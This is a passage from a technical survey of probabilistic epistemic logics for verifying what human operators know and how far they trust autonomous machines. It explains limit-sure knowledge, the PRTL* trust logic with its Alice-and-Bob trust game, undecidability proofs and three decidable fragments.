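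With this restriction, a designer can require that the operator be at least 90% sure of any fault 20 seconds after the pump starts, but not that the operator "always" or "eventually" be that sure. This matters little for a task that soon ends and restarts, such as a Therac-25 treatment, whose runs had at most five steps in Moses and Shamo's analysis. It matters more for a power station that runs for months. The implemented method also covers only one agent, so it cannot check a requirement that the operator be 90% sure that the machine is 95% sure of something. That requirement is still decidable when the time is limited, because a program could list all the histories and calculate both agents' probabilities, but the computation would be larger.

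### Weaker memory or no degrees

The undecidability proof from probabilistic automata does not apply to an operator who has a clock but no memory. However, the logic of Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko cannot directly express that an operator who sees the lamp lit is at least 90% sure of a fault. This requires comparing the probability of "lit and fault" with 0.9 times the probability of "lit", and their logic allows only one probability in each comparison. Van der Meyden and Patra announced an extension that would cover such beliefs and leave fewer thresholds undecided. A designer who accepts an operator without memory can check requirements over unlimited time, but must avoid certain thresholds and assume that the operator forgets each reading as soon as the next appears. For the lamp with two readings, this assumption would mean ignoring the most useful evidence she has.

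Another way to keep the problem decidable is to allow only the probabilities 0 and 1. For statements in the branching-time language CTL, van der Meyden and Patra prove that an operator gives p probability 1 exactly when she knows p. The methods for plain knowledge then apply, but a lamp with false alarms still counts as worthless, as it does under plain knowledge.

The equivalence does not extend to every statement about the future. Suppose a bulb has a 1% chance of burning out each day. The probability that it will eventually burn out is 1, but the operator does not know that it will, because a run in which it lasts forever has probability zero but is still possible.

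### Approaching certainty

Huang and Kwiatkowska's restriction lies between certainty and arbitrary thresholds. An agent has "limit-sure" knowledge if its degree of belief gets as close to 1 as anyone could ask. Their example is a requirement for diagnosis:

For every ε > 0, whenever a fault occurs, the observer will eventually be at least 1 − ε sure that it has occurred.

Requiring the observer to be limit-sure is weaker than requiring knowledge. Suppose a component fails with probability 1/2 in each hour and stays failed, and the observer sees only the clock. She never knows that it has failed, because it might have survived every hour. But her degree of belief that it has failed rises from 1/2 to 3/4 to 7/8 and so on, approaching 1, so she is limit-sure. A program that tracked only the set of possible states would miss this, because "still working" always remains in the set.

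Suppose that one component in ten comes from a batch that never fails. The observer's degree of belief then never rises above 0.9. To tell the two cases apart, Huang and Kwiatkowska's method tracks a second set inside the first. This second set contains states in which the fault has not occurred. It loses no probability over time, because all successors of its states also fit what the observer sees and stay in the set. The states of the durable components form such a set. If one persists forever, the observer can never become limit-sure. The exact probabilities again make no difference, so the number of possible combinations is finite. With ten states, there are at most 590,490 combinations of an actual state and the two sets, before the program takes the rest of the formula into account.

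The method works only for facts that have the same value in every initial state and change at most once in a run, such as "a fault has occurred". Model checking is PSPACE-complete for these facts, as it is for linear-time formulas without knowledge operators. Huang and Kwiatkowska conjecture that limit-sure knowledge is undecidable for other facts. Theorists have already proved that no algorithm can decide whether a probabilistic automaton accepts words with probabilities arbitrarily close to 1.

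A designer can therefore check whether an operator with unlimited time and perfect recall will eventually become virtually certain that a valve has broken. She cannot check whether the operator knows that the valve is broken now, if a mechanic may have repaired it and it may have broken again. She also cannot set a threshold of 90% certainty, which may be all the operator needs before shutting the plant down. The language has no formulas for one agent's beliefs about another's, so it cannot express how sure the operator is that the machine has detected the fault.

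## A logic of human trust in machines and its decidable parts

An operator who leaves a task to an autonomous machine must judge both whether its components work and what it is trying to do. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, proposed a logic for such judgements called PRTL* (probabilistic rational temporal logic). It combines time and probability with one agent's beliefs about another agent's goals and intentions. One of their motives was a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot, reported in 2016, which they attribute to the driver trusting his car too much.

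They take their idea of trust from Falcone and Castelfranchi, who treat it as a set of beliefs about another agent in relation to a particular goal. If A trusts B's competence, A believes that B can achieve the goal, and if A trusts B's disposition, A believes that B is willing to. For example, a driver might be sure that her car can brake for a cyclist but doubt that it will.

### Actions and changes of mind

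The model is a stochastic game. All the agents choose their actions at the same time, and their combined choice determines the probability of each possible next state. Every agent has a set of goals and exactly one intention. Goals are stable attitudes, such as a willingness to take risks. An intention is a plan the agent has committed to, and it determines how the agent acts. A run of the game includes both actions and changes of mind as steps.

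The cognitive mechanism lists the goals and intentions that an agent may adopt in each state. Huang and colleagues call these "legal". A separate function, the cognitive strategy, gives the probability that the agent adopts each of them after a given history. An intention can be legal even if the agent would never adopt it, so the logic can distinguish ability from willingness.

Agents have perfect recall and a clock, but they cannot see each other's goals and intentions. An agent reasons about these using preference functions, which give, for each state, the probability with which it expects another agent to adopt each set of goals or each intention. The name is misleading, because the functions describe what the agent expects, not what it likes. Unlike Van der Meyden and Patra's agents, who all share one prior, two agents here can have different expectations about the same machine, and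 either can be wrong.

### The trust game

Huang and colleagues illustrate the logic with a game between Alice, who has 10 dollars, and Bob, who has 5. If Alice withholds her money, the game ends and both keep what they have. If she invests it with Bob, he turns the pooled 15 dollars into 40 and then chooses whether to share. If he shares, each gets 20 dollars; otherwise he has 40 and she has nothing. A purely selfish Bob would keep all the money, so a selfish Alice would not invest, but experiments have not confirmed that people play this way.

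Alice's goal is to be either "active" or "passive". An active Alice invests with probability 0.9 and a passive one with probability 0.3. Bob is either an "investor", who wants long-term profits, or an "opportunist". An opportunist always keeps the money. An investor shares it if he is more than 70% sure that Alice is active, because he then hopes to gain her trust for future deals. The preference functions are as follows:

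- Bob expects Alice to be active with probability 2/3.
- Alice expects Bob to be an investor with probability 1/2.
- Alice expects an investor to share with probability 3/4, and an opportunist never to share.

Before Alice acts, Bob's degree of belief that she is active is 2/3, which is below his threshold. If she invests, Bayes' rule raises it to

(2/3 × 0.9) / (2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7,

so an investor will share. Her investment makes the money available and also makes him willing to share it.

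Before acting, an active Alice gives probability 0.9 × 1/2 × 3/4 = 27/80, or about 34%, to the outcome in which she invests and Bob shares. Once she has invested and Bob has privately decided whether to share, her degree of belief that he will share is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, or 37.5%. The figure is higher only because it is now certain that she has invested, as she has learned nothing about Bob.

Alice would learn something about Bob if they played again. Huang and colleagues suggest a repeated game but do not calculate one. Suppose Bob's goals and Alice's expectations of investors and opportunists stay the same. If Bob keeps the money in the first round, the probability that he is an investor falls to (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/5. If he shares it, she knows that he is an investor, since she expects opportunists never to share.

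| What Alice has seen Bob do | Her belief that he is an investor | Her belief that he will share her next investment |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| share the money once | 1 | 3/4 |
| keep the money once | 1/5 | 3/20 |

### Able and willing

The formula CT_{A,B}^{≥q} ψ expresses competence trust, and DT_{A,B}^{≥q} ψ expresses disposition trust. Both are averages over the histories that A considers possible, weighted by A's degree of belief in each:

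A has competence trust of at least q in B for ψ if the average probability of ψ is at least q when B adopts, in each history, the legal intention that makes ψ most likely.

A has disposition trust of at least q in B for ψ if the average probability of ψ is at least q even when, in each history, B adopts the intention that makes ψ least likely among those it might really adopt.

After Alice has invested, the two kinds of trust and her ordinary degree of belief that Bob will share all have different values:

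| | If Bob is an investor | If Bob is an opportunist | Average for Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| competence trust | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| disposition trust | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| belief that he will share | 3/4 | 0 | 3/8 |

Her competence trust is complete because Bob can share no matter what his goals are. Her disposition trust is higher than her belief because it uses Bob's actual strategy in the model, where an investor always shares after an investment. Her belief uses her own expectation that an investor shares only three times out of four.

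Alice's trust depends on a strategy she cannot see, which is odd. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe an alternative definition based on her expectations, under which her disposition trust would also be 3/8. They kept the simpler definition because the alternative requires preferences about preferences when one agent reasons about another's trust.

The choice matters to an analyst who is looking for overtrust. Suppose a driver expects her car to brake for a stationary lorry, but in its present mode the car never intends to. If she knows the mode, her disposition trust is zero, however confidently she reads her newspaper. The belief operator does represent her mistake. Once the car has formed its intention, the formula

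B_h^{≥0.9} F brake ∧ P^{≤0.1} F brake

says that she is at least 90% sure that the car will brake, although the real probability is at most 10%.

However, the logic cannot directly represent a driver who overestimates what her car can do. All agents use the true probabilities for the effects of actions, and an agent can expect another to adopt only legal intentions. The analyst could represent a defective sensor as one of the car's "goals", since the driver may have wrong expectations about those, but this would stretch the meaning of the word. Trust formulas also assume that once an agent has adopted the intention in question, nobody changes their mind again, so a driver's trust that the car will stop at the next junction does not cover the possibility that it switches modes on the way.

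Huang and colleagues also define two kinds of dependence. A depends strongly on B for ψ if B's choice of intention decides whether ψ is as likely as A requires. Weak dependence compares what A expects from B's intentions with the best A could achieve by changing her own. An operator faces a similar question when she decides whether to hand over control.

### Why the whole history matters

In the repeated game, Bob's odds that Alice is active start at 2 to 1. An active Alice is three times as likely to invest as a passive one and one-seventh as likely to withhold, so each investment multiplies the odds by 3 and each withholding divides them by 7. Every combination of the numbers of investments and withholdings gives different odds, so there is no limit to the number of possible degrees of belief, as with the pump's red and green lights.

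His behaviour depends on his degree of belief. If Alice withholds her money in the first round and invests in the second, his degree of belief is 6/13, and he keeps her money even if he is an investor. If she invests again in the third round, it reaches 18/25, just above his threshold, and he shares if he is an investor. A program therefore could not predict what he will do from the current state of the game alone.

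For Bob, a program could keep the two counts. But Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can check every formula of the logic against every model, even when the formula concerns only one agent's beliefs and that agent's intentions don't depend on its beliefs. Their proof is essentially van der Meyden and Patra's, which turns the question of whether a probabilistic automaton accepts at least one word into one about an agent's degree of belief.

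They also prove a second result, which concerns the agents' intentions. Bob's strategy comes from a "guard", a condition on his beliefs that must hold before he adopts an intention. In practice an analyst would write guards like this one and leave a program to work out the resulting strategies. Huang and colleagues show that no program can always do so:

1. Take a probabilistic automaton and build two copies of a system that simulates it. The agent sees the letters but not the automaton's state.
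2. Start the agent in the first copy. It can move to the second copy only by adopting a certain intention.
3. Give that intention a guard: the agent must be at least, say, 90% sure that the automaton is in a final state.
4. The agent can then reach the second copy exactly when the automaton accepts some word with a probability of at least 90%. No algorithm can decide this for every automaton.

Suppose an operator is told to take manual control once she is at least 90% sure that the autopilot has failed. No algorithm can determine, for every model of an autopilot, whether she could ever take control. A program that checks such models may therefore be unable to work out what the people in them will do, even before the designer has written down any requirement.

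### Three decidable fragments

Huang and colleagues identify three restricted versions of the problem that algorithms can solve. All three assume that an agent's intention fixes its next action. The trust game does not quite meet this condition, since an active Alice invests only nine times out of ten, but Huang and colleagues say their results are easy to adapt.

The first is the bounded fragment, BPRTL*. Its formulas cannot contain "until", "always" or "eventually". Each "next" must come directly after a probability operator or after "in every continuation" or "in some continuation", and belief and trust operators may nest only to a fixed depth. The truth of such a formula depends on only a limited number of future steps, so the program can store all the agents' observations up to that point as part of the state. With ten states and five steps, the program needs five slots, each of which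 is empty or holds one of at most ten combined observations. This gives at most 10 × 11^5, or about 1.6 million, combinations of state and stored observations.

The time needed grows at most exponentially with the number of steps the formula covers, and for a fixed formula it is polynomial in the size of the system. Huang and colleagues show that the problem is PSPACE-hard, using a game in which two agents set the variables of a logical formula by changing their intentions. The exact complexity lies between these two bounds. Of the three fragments, only this one keeps guards, which let an operator's intentions depend on what she believes. It also allows nested beliefs and any threshold.

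The second fragment, PRTL*_1, brings back "until" and "always" but has no guards. A formula can describe the beliefs or trust of only one agent, and it can contain only a limited number of belief and trust operators, which cannot be nested or placed inside a probability operator. Along any run of the system, the belief and trust formulas must also have the same values whenever the agent considers the same set of states possible. With these restrictions, the problem is PSPACE-complete.

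The condition on the system excludes many realistic displays. Each lit reading of the pump's unreliable lamp raises the operator's degree of belief in a fault, although "fault" and "no fault" both remain possible. A system that lets her keep reading the lamp violates the condition, so this fragment cannot handle an operator who gradually learns from unreliable evidence. Huang and colleagues explain that the undecidable cases arise when probability flows back and forth between the states that an agent considers possible, which the condition prevents. The condition does allow a single self-test at the start, as long as nothing the operator sees afterwards gives evidence about the result.

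The third fragment, PQRTL*_1, takes only polynomial time, but it allows just one pattern of requirement for belief and a similar one for trust:

G(ψ → P^{≥q} F B_h^{≥1} ψ).

This means that whenever ψ is true, the probability is at least q that the operator will eventually be certain of it. The fact ψ must stay true once it becomes true and must not be about belief or trust.

Read literally, the formula requires the operator's degree of belief to reach exactly 1 at some moment, which never happens if the lamp gives false alarms. The algorithm in effect checks a weaker condition, that her degree of belief approaches 1. This is limit-sure knowledge, as in the earlier work by Huang and Kwiatkowska. The algorithm runs two copies of the system that look the same to the operator, and in the second copy ψ never becomes true. It then searches for loops in which both copies produce every sequence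 of observations with the same probability. Once the system is in such a loop, nothing she sees can help her tell whether ψ has become true. With the unreliable lamp the probabilities differ, so her degree of belief approaches 1 without reaching it, and the algorithm counts this as success. A pass therefore doesn't guarantee that the operator will ever be certain.

The table gives one requirement for a driver and her car that each fragment can still express, and one that it cannot:

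| Fragment | Complexity | Can still express | Can no longer express |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | PSPACE-hard, at most exponential time | three steps into a handover, she is at least 90% sure that the car is at least 80% sure she is ready | she is at least 90% sure of this at every moment of the drive |
| PRTL*_1 | PSPACE-complete | she stays at least 90% sure that the car intends to stop until it has stopped | she is at least 90% sure that the car is at least 95% sure there is ice |
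| PQRTL*_1 | polynomial time | if the brakes fail for good, there is at least a 99% chance that she eventually becomes certain of it | if the brakes fail for good, she is at least 90% sure of it within ten steps |

### Where an operator's expectations would come from

Huang and colleagues made up the numbers in the trust game's preference functions for the example. For a real operator, someone would have to determine them. If a model has 1,000 states and the machine can adopt any of four intentions, the operator's expectations about those intentions alone can require 3,000 probabilities. The difficulty of writing down what an operator knows thus becomes a difficulty of finding the right numbers, much as it did with the guessed costs in the model of a passenger's attention.

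Huang and colleagues suggest that expectations may reflect past experience, personal preferences and social norms, and that an analyst with no information can treat all the possibilities as equally likely. The result then depends on how finely the analyst divides the possibilities, which is also a weakness of counting every state equally in the flight 447 model.

They also mention trust sensors, which estimate how much a person trusts a machine from measurements of brain activity and skin conductance. Such a sensor could help test a model, but a single reading would not determine the preference functions. Alice's 3/8 could come from a 1/2 chance that Bob is an investor and a 3/4 chance that an investor shares, or from a 3/4 chance that he is an investor and a 1/2 chance that an investor shares. A perfect sensor would show 3/8 in both cases. But if Bob then kept the money, her belief that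 he would share next time would fall to 15% in the first case and 30% in the second. Researchers would have to measure people's trust repeatedly, before and after events that ought to change it, and assume that people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

People probably don't follow that rule exactly, and they certainly don't remember every observation. Huang and colleagues propose adding memory decay, so that recent experience counts for more. If the model discarded observations after a certain time, the problem would also become decidable. *Verification of Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems with Forgetful Strategies* (Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues, 2024) gives an exponential-time method for a different logic by considering only strategies without memory. This restriction limits the information agents can act on, but a model of an operator who forgets must also limit what she can believe.

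The 2019 paper reports no implementation of PRTL* and no test with people. It leaves a model checker to future work and recommends starting with the bounded fragment, because the restrictions on the other two fragments make them less practical. Other researchers have built tools for different logics of trust. Drawel, Bentahar and Qu (2020), in *Computationally Grounded Quantitative Trust with Time*, implemented a model-checking algorithm for degrees of trust and tried it on a health-care scenario. Bentahar, Drawel and Sadiki (2022), in *Quantitative Group Trust*, translated formulas about trust within a group so that an existing algorithm can check them. Neither implements PRTL*, so it is still unknown whether the logic's trust values match those of real operators.
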